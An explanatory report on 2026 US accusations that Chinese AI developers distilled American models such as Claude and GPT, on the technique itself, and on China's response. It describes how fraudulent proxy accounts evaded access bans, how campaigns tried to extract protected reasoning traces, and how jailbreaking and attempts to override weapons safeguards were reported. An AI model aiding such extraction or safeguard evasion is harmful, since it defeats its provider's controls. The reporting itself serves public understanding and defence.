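# US accusations that Chinese AI companies distil American models, and China's warning of countermeasures

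## What distillation is and why US companies forbid rivals to use it

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of training their AI models on the outputs of American ones, without permission and on an industrial scale. American AI companies had made similar accusations earlier in the year. MeriTalk reported that the agencies named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and listed Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models these companies had used. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes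 U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Neither government objects to the technique itself. In the advisory, the US agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*), and the Chinese ministry calls it a neutral technical means that companies everywhere use. They disagree about whose models developers may use as teachers and how developers may get access to them. Much then depends on what passes from teacher to student, and how much of it still passes when the student's developer can see only text.

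### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. A very large neural network, or a group of networks with averaged predictions, can be accurate but cost too much to run for millions of users. The researchers wanted to cut that cost, so they asked whether a small network could learn to do nearly as well by imitating the large one.

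It can, because a network produces more than its final answer. A network that labels pictures computes a score zᵢ for every possible label i, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher T flattens the probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". The relative probabilities of the wrong answers reflect what the network has learned about which things resemble each other. An ordinary training label, which is just the word "BMW", doesn't contain this information.

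Some invented numbers make the effect of the temperature visible. Say the teacher gives the three labels scores of 3, 1 and 0.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The order of the labels stays the same, but at T = 2 the two wrong answers together have about 37% of the probability, compared with 16% at T = 1. A student that has to match the whole row therefore gets more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

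In training, the student computes its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour, also called weights) to reduce this loss:

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A higher temperature weakens the corrections the student receives by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying the loss by T² restores them. When the right answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second, ordinary loss for getting them right, which they found should usually carry much less weight than the first. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

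Suppose a student has the BMW right but the other two swapped, with scores of 3, 0 and 1. Training on the label alone would never correct the swap, because the student gives "BMW" a probability of 0.84 either way. But the swap raises the distillation loss above its minimum, by about 0.07 at T = 1 and 0.18 at T = 2.

Experiments supported the idea. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they adjusted a single number in it, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

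A language model can serve as teacher in the same way, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that might come next. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines the loss as a sum over these positions, with each term measuring how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A page of text therefore gives the student hundreds of rows like the ones in the table, each with many thousands of columns.

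### When the developer sees only text

All of this assumes that the developer can look inside the teacher, which a rival's customer normally cannot do. Customers use Claude or GPT through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive text back. The probabilities stay on the provider's servers. Researchers call distillation white-box when the developer can see inside the teacher and black-box when it can't. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual white-box methods are infeasible in the black-box case. In the loss, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the teacher's row of probabilities is replaced by a 1 for the token it wrote and a 0 for every other token. A customer who receives the answer "BMW" therefore doesn't learn how probable the teacher considered "garbage truck" or "carrot".

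So the developer uses a simpler method, which goes back to translation software. It collects a large set of prompts, records the teacher's response to each, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, having read the prompt and the response up to that point. The sum covers the response only. The tokens of the prompt do not count, as *SODA* (2026) specifies in its account of the method, since the aim is to answer like the teacher and not to ask like the user. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The only peculiarity is that another model wrote the examples.

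A student model can apparently learn a lot from a very small sample of what its teacher might have written. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, could see all of their teacher's probabilities, but they also tried training a small translation model on only the sentences that the teacher produced. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Yet in translation between German and English, the one translation that a simple search drew from the teacher accounted for, on average, only 1.3% of the probability the teacher assigned to all possible translations.

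A developer can also recover some of the lost information by sampling many responses to the same prompt. The frequencies of the different answers then approach the teacher's probabilities, and the average text-only loss approaches the full loss. This is one reason to pay for a large volume of responses. The bigger reason is probably that more prompts can cover a wider range of skills. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer chooses which skills to transfer by choosing what to ask and how often.

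Distillation for a narrow purpose does not necessarily require enormous amounts of data. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model.

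The method has two known weaknesses. First, the student is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, which compound over a long task. Second, the strongest teacher is not always the best one for a given student. Van Duijn and colleagues report that small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's elaborate reasoning, which may be too long or complex for them to learn from.

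### Answers, reasoning and grades

The most familiar use of a teacher model is to write example answers for training a student model. These may be finished computer programs, solutions to exercises, or the steps a model takes to operate a piece of software. The developer may also use the teacher to write the questions, because a training programme needs tens of thousands of varied tasks and a strong model can generate them.

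Distillation can also use the teacher's reasoning. Current models work through a hard problem in text before they give a final answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace is more useful for training than an answer alone because each of its tokens is a target in the loss. If the answer to a mathematical problem is "42", the student has only a token or two to match, and it can learn to produce them without learning any method that would work on the next problem. A trace of two thousand tokens gives it two thousand targets, covering the choice of approach, the intermediate results, and perhaps the correction of an error.

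*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compared models trained on answers alone with models trained on answers and traces. It trained a version of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each way on a task that required weighing conflicting evidence and declining to answer when appropriate. The versions trained with traces did better on every measure. Their answer quality was 11.6 points higher for Llama and 16.8 points higher for Qwen. The largest gain was in the share of refusals that were warranted, which was 18.6 points higher for Llama and 19.6 for Qwen. The runs with traces used 3% to 6% more examples, too few to explain much of the gap.

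How much traces help depends on the kind of trace. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tested traces built from the student's own attempts, repaired where an attempt had failed, on questions that take several steps to answer. Across four student models, these traces worked better than either bare answers or the student's unrepaired reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical questions, the distilled model answered more accurately, but its written reasoning became less reliable, even when the final answer was right. All three experiments concern narrow tasks, and the first two used fairly small students. They make it plausible that traces would help a company building a leading model, but they do not show by how much.

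The American companies evidently think the help is substantial. Many of them withhold their best models' traces from users, or show only a summary, to give a student less to copy. The withheld text is called protected reasoning, and attempts to get at it are among the things the companies complain about most.

The third use of a teacher is to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common. A simple program can score arithmetic. CNAS gives the harder example of translating a body of software from one programming language to another while keeping every interconnected feature. Only a very capable grader can judge whether that has worked, and a developer without one may use a rival's model. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes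 a related method in which the student makes several attempts at each prompt and receives feedback that draws on the teacher's responses. Because the student practises on its own writing, this avoids the compounding mistakes that come from studying only the teacher's.

Grading is less like copying in the everyday sense, because the student may receive only numerical scores from the teacher and never see a sentence it wrote. It still counts as distillation because the student trains on the teacher's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused Chinese developers of using Claude for all three purposes and named DeepSeek as the one that had used it as a grader. CNAS adds that a strong model can also clean a rival's training data by removing duplicates and errors.

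### Four things that people confuse

In the most common kind of distillation, a company distils its own large model, which was expensive to train, into smaller, cheaper ones for its customers. Anthropic says that leading AI companies do this routinely. Because they own the teacher model, they can use its full probabilities and need no one's permission. Some companies also let paying customers distil their models. OpenAI, for example, offers tools with which a business can distil an OpenAI model into a custom version for use on OpenAI's own service.

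A developer may also distil an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The owner has already given permission, within the limits of the licence, and a developer that runs the model on its own machines can see its output probabilities as well as its text. China's Commerce Ministry cites this practice when it accuses Washington of double standards. It says that Chinese open models are available to American companies, and that some of those companies have disclosed distilling them extensively. If so, American companies value the technique, but this doesn't show that they have done what they accuse Chinese companies of, which is distilling models such as Claude and GPT without their makers' permission.

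Unauthorised distillation means distilling a rival company's model in breach of its terms of use. Accusers use stronger terms, such as Anthropic's "distillation attacks" and CNAS's "adversarial distillation". The CNAS term is also narrower, covering only the extraction of capabilities from American systems for the benefit of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that secretly trained its model on Claude's answers would break the same contract as a Chinese one, but the CNAS definition would not cover it.

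Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights. Someone who copies the file that holds a model's parameters has the model itself, with all of its abilities, and can run it the same day. Someone who distils gets only text, through the service that the company sells to the public. They need chips and a reasonably good model of their own to train on that text, and they end up with a different model that has some of the teacher's skills. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce everything that a leading model can do. But it is harder to prevent than theft of the weights. American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, and CNAS observes that these defences do not stop distillation, because a distiller never needs access to the weights.

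### What the terms forbid

So US companies rely first on their contracts. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids business customers to use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". There are two exceptions. Customers may build models that only sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell them, and they may customise OpenAI's own models through its service. The ban covers "output" of any kind, so it seems to apply to grades as well as essays. Separate clauses forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", reselling account access, trading API keys, and trying to get around usage limits.

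Anthropic also forbids customers to train competing systems without its permission. Google's additional terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, and from trying to extract or replicate the models behind it.

Under the OpenAI agreement, the customer owns the output, and OpenAI assigns to the customer any rights it may have in the text. OpenAI therefore objects that a distiller broke a promise about how to use the text. Whether breaking such a promise is also unlawful is a separate question.

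US companies have a commercial motive for forbidding rivals to distil their models. A company that builds a leading model pays for the research, the data and the failed experiments, and recovers the money by selling access. Anthropic says that a competitor who distils can acquire the same capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic is an interested party and "a fraction" is vague, but it is hard to dispute that distilling is faster and cheaper. Distillers pay for their requests like any other customer, but CNAS judges that this revenue does not make up for the harm of strengthening a competitor, which would explain why the companies refuse their business.

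This motive applies to every competitor, and OpenAI's ban on competing models does not mention any country. Separate rules restrict access by region. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. OpenAI forbids use outside a list of supported countries and territories. A Chinese company that trains a model on Claude's answers therefore breaks two rules, one on who may use the service and one on what they may use it for. Evidence of forbidden access is not by itself evidence of distillation, because a person in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to tidy up a letter breaks only the first rule.

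Beijing objects to the regional rule in particular. In the fuller Chinese text of its September reply (Xinhua, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*, 2026), the Commerce Ministry says certain American AI companies abuse their competitive advantage by writing broad regional limits into their user agreements. It suspects that the US government's accusations serve to give those terms official backing.

### The link to chips

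Beyond the companies' revenue, Washington is concerned about its export controls, which restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead by limiting the computing power with which Chinese developers can train and run their models, and CNAS believes they have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. Distillation partly offsets the controls. The teacher's answers come from chips in the provider's data centres, so a Chinese developer can save its own scarce chips for training the student, though it still needs chips for that. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the American model solves a difficult problem once, in a single expensive query, and the Chinese team can then train on the solution as often as it likes. Anthropic, which has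 long supported the controls, argues that distillation is a reason to keep them, because distilling on a large scale itself takes advanced chips and a developer with fewer of them can distil less.

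## How the accusations grew, January 2025 to August 2026

The first public complaint concerned DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and reported low training costs and modest hardware, which seemed to show that the chip controls were failing. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's output, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security institute in Washington. If the claim was right, DeepSeek's cost figures left out work that OpenAI had paid for.

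OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation but did not publish them. To confirm the charge, an outsider would need to know who controlled the suspicious accounts, what they asked for, and whether DeepSeek trained R1 on the responses. OpenAI's records could show the first two, but OpenAI cannot see DeepSeek's training data. A resemblance between R1's answers and ChatGPT's would not settle the question either, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and any developer who trains on web pages picks some of it up.

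As the claim was repeated, it was stated with more certainty. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model. But external data can mean many things, and the phrase does not identify OpenAI as the source.

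OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). When DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers made a similar accusation against it involving Google's Gemini, FDD writes. The companies did not give the public anything more specific until half a year later.

### Three reports in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American developers. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. According to FDD, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party services that got around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek relied on unauthorised resellers. OpenAI also mentioned possible attempts to override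 the safeguards (training and filters) meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

Most of this is evidence of forbidden access, which any user in China has a reason to hide, and not of distillation itself.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, described a rise during 2025 in attempts to extract the abilities of Google's models. In one campaign, the senders submitted more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only in summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. By Google's account, its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the attempt mostly failed.

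Google did not say who was behind the campaign. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and "private sector entities all over the world", and said it had seen no direct attacks on its leading models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Chinese state hackers appear elsewhere in the report, but for using Gemini to help with their hacking, not for distillation. But Mahmood soon cited the report to the House committee in support of the claim that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

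Anthropic's report of 23 February was the most detailed. Anthropic named three Chinese developers and gave the number of exchanges for each, counting one request to a model and its response as an exchange. In total it counted over 16 million, made through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Stated grounds for naming the developer |
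|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading; politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

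In the table, agents are models that use other software to carry out a task in many steps. Metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request. Anthropic said it had also compared network addresses, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It said it had high confidence in all three attributions.

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three and the only one in OpenAI's memo, accounts for about 1%. But DeepSeek's requests seem unusually purposeful. Some were for written-out step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and others were for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects, and there are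 few other obvious reasons to want such text in bulk. The accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made it harder to see that they were connected. Anthropic said Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

MiniMax's campaign was the only one of the three that Anthropic reported catching in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presented this as a sign that MiniMax was following its releases closely. The switch proves little on its own, since many ordinary customers also move to a new model on the day it appears. It is stronger evidence when combined with 13 million exchanges concentrated on a few skills and a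 schedule that matched MiniMax's product plans.

Anthropic could not have recognised the campaigns from single requests. Its example was a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any business might send. Anthropic said it could identify the campaigns because tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The average account would not have stood out by volume either, since sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which one busy programmer could easily produce.

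Anthropic said the developers got these accounts from commercial services that resell access to American models. In China, such a grey-market service is often called a transfer station. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. It also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes Anthropic's totals harder to interpret. The company did not explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic or say whether the 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 it attributed to the three developers.

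Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the report "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a summary of the evidence. Without the logs, nobody outside the company and its partners could check whether the metadata pointed to the companies Anthropic named. There are decent reasons for keeping logs private, such as protecting other customers' confidentiality and not showing resellers how to avoid detection. Anthropic also gave a count for each named company and described how it had identified them, which was much more than OpenAI had offered in 2025. It was still inferring from the pattern of requests that the responses had been used in training. It is a separate question whether such volumes could have made much difference to the Chinese models.

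*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the public reaction as notably sceptical, with many commentators accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy over its own use of other people's text. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits, but it had cut off the access it knew about and was urging Washington to tighten controls on chips and AI services.

### The White House memo of April 2026

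In April, a House committee responded by publishing an investigation of how China obtains chips and AI technology. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarises the investigation. The investigators found that Chinese users and firms had kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after the American companies tightened their controls. Developers had made about 11,000 modified copies of two public collections of software for relaying requests. On a Chinese shopping site, the leading listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, at a fraction of Anthropic's price.

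These figures are good evidence that people get around the regional bans, but much weaker evidence of distillation. The committee nevertheless called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". It also named large organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University, as customers of the relay services. That is more suggestive of distillation, but even an AI company has many uses for Claude other than training a competitor.

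Representative Bill Huizenga had already introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish a list of the extractors, and the president could choose to freeze their property.

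On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model breaks its own rules) to expose proprietary information. The companies had already made this accusation against particular competitors, and the memo made it the stated view of the US government.

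Kratsios conceded in the memo, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He said the harm was that foreign developers could release products that looked comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and could also strip out security measures and mechanisms meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he also suggested that the developers should have little confidence in their own models, because detection would improve and leave them with "fragile foundations". Describing the same models as both unreliable and a serious commercial threat is a little awkward, though a cheap product can take customers from an expensive one without matching it.

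The government said it had information to support the charge. But Just Security noted that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies that were complaining, and that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer's work. Its judgement of the evidence is more telling because the article argues for sanctions.

Kratsios promised that the administration would share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate with each other, work with them on best practices for detection and defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. The Next Web pointed out that the memo was a non-binding policy statement and announced no sanctions or other enforcement. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, welcomed the memo as an important move, according to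 the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American embassies to warn their host governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a column on the national-security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) accepted the accusations but doubted that any of this would deter anyone. Uren thought the promised measures were reasonable and would make some difference, but said they resembled what the United States had tried, without success, during twenty years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. Uren also expected Chinese developers to put all their effort into getting around the new defences, because AI matters so much to them.

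Uren was most disappointed that the memo did not mention chips, which the column calls the only structural advantage the United States has in AI. The column cites DeepSeek's V4 model as evidence that chip controls work. DeepSeek had tried to train V4 on Huawei processors, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release considerably. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. Uren suspected the omission was political, because President Trump was due to meet President Xi about two weeks later and a quarrel over chips could have spoiled the meeting.

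Just Security was more hopeful, arguing that sanctions give a government the most leverage before it imposes them, because it can offer to hold them back if the other side changes its behaviour. The article said that an official assessment, a public list and a discretionary power to sanction would make the threat credible. It also identified an obstacle in how little information American AI companies were sharing about distillation. Their lawyers feared that cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law, and the article said only federal guidance could remove that fear.

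The leverage argument depends on Chinese developers believing that penalties will follow, and in April they had seen none.

### Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba

Events in the next six weeks seemed to support Uren. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accusing a much larger company, Alibaba. It attributed over 28.8 million exchanges, across almost 25,000 accounts it called fraudulent, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

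That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The six-week total was far more than Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Anthropic called the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). The operators focused on software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

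If Anthropic's dates and attribution are right, the campaign began the day before Kratsios issued his memo and continued for six weeks after it, so neither the memo nor the defences Anthropic had announced in February stopped it. The growth in the numbers may partly reflect better detection, because Anthropic had been improving its tools for finding distillation.

In the letter, Anthropic again asked the government for help. It wanted Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify the antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about distillation, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. Stricter chip controls would not have addressed unauthorised distillation directly. Existing export controls did not cover it, however large the scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune*.

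In a June memo, the president told the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to work with companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying. Government Executive (2026) lists distillation among the concerns behind the memo.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of sanctions

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one of the largest a Chinese developer had published. Moonshot said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a pretty good model, according to 环球网's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

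The following week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration would investigate whether Chinese developers had distilled American models, and that sanctions were possible, according to TechNews' *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁* (2026). Bessent also said that the government had found "watermarks" of American language models in Chinese ones, 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) reports. Presumably he meant traces of an American model's output that remained in a Chinese model trained on it. If officials published these traces, independent researchers could test the claim, because many Chinese models are open to download.

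On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name in a post on X. He said the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, had switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make K3. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand. He said Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models, but ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states the charge as fact in its headline. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

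*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) pointed out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI researchers objected publicly, and that some called the accusation political or reckless. Their main objection was that too little time had passed between the two models' releases. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days must be a world record. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also said that distillation alone could not produce a model like K3 in so short a time.

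The public regained access to Fable on 1 July. The US government had restricted the model on 12 June. A bipartisan group of lawmakers called this a significant new use of export controls, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Moonshot could therefore also have had a brief opportunity in June, before the restriction.

Even so, the objection is strong against the idea that Fable was the basis of K3, because nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from nothing in two or three weeks. It is weaker against a more limited version of the charge. Supervised fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and takes far less time than the initial training, so a developer with a nearly finished model could add examples from a new teacher model shortly before release. Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests that a developer with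 user accounts already in place can switch to a new model within a day. The objection also does not apply to older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using on a large scale months before Fable existed. Kratsios's allegation about American models in general is thus easier to believe than his allegation about Fable, and he published no evidence for either.

### The startups' appeal

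Talk of a crackdown alarmed many American companies because they were using Chinese models themselves. Press reports had said that the administration was considering a ban on these models. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association, backed by nearly 200 startups and other companies, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios to ask for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The signatories included the startup incubator Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

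The founders argued that a ban would deprive Americans of the models while developers in other markets went on downloading them, so the technology would still spread and American startups would be less competitive, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. Many had built products on Chinese open-weight models because they could not afford to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for every request. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, said a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business.

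Doshi is an interested party and the estimate is a guess, but American companies did depend on Chinese models. Chinese models handled nearly 60% of the tokens in American companies' requests through OpenRouter, according to the service, which offers many developers' models in one place. The share across all American business was probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model.

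The appeal revealed that American companies have conflicting interests. Unauthorised distillation harms those that sell access to leading American models. If it also improves Chinese open models, other American companies benefit, and a ban on using Chinese models in the United States would take that benefit away and send their business to Anthropic and OpenAI. The startups could object to a ban without taking a view on whether Moonshot had copied Claude. A ban would also not stop Chinese developers from querying American models, although it would reduce the reward for doing so.

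Much larger companies joined in on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the signatories of an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which did not mention China. They warned that such restrictions would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026). Some signatories had a stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Meta has published its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already praised the Chinese models and said that excellent open models deserved to be used.

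Others in Washington wanted the government to go further. In a letter to Lutnick at the end of July, Senator Tom Cotton's office called for strict export controls and for measures against a growing dependence on Chinese models. Cotton warned that developers could hide backdoors in these models that an audit might miss. That concern applies whether or not the developers used distillation. China's Commerce Ministry was quick to cite the startups' appeal, in a statement on 27 July that rejected the accusations as unfounded.

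### The meeting in Chengdu

The two governments also discussed distillation privately that month. At meetings in Chengdu, China, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators they were concerned about developers collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual-property theft. The discussions became public only in November, when Reuters described them in the investigation published by AsiaOne, citing three people familiar with the talks.

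The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it constituted intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a single US official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. It is consistent with Beijing's public statements at the time, and the offer would have committed China to very little, because the Americans had said only that some distillation could be theft and the two governments had not agreed on which kinds were.

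## The joint advisory of the NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026

In his June memo, President Trump had told the director of the National Security Agency to help companies protect their models from copying. On 8 September the agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Joint advisories usually warn about hackers, and this one followed the same pattern. It named the actors, listed their methods, and sorted these by MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) read this as a sign that the government wants distillation treated as the work of an adversary rather than a business dispute.

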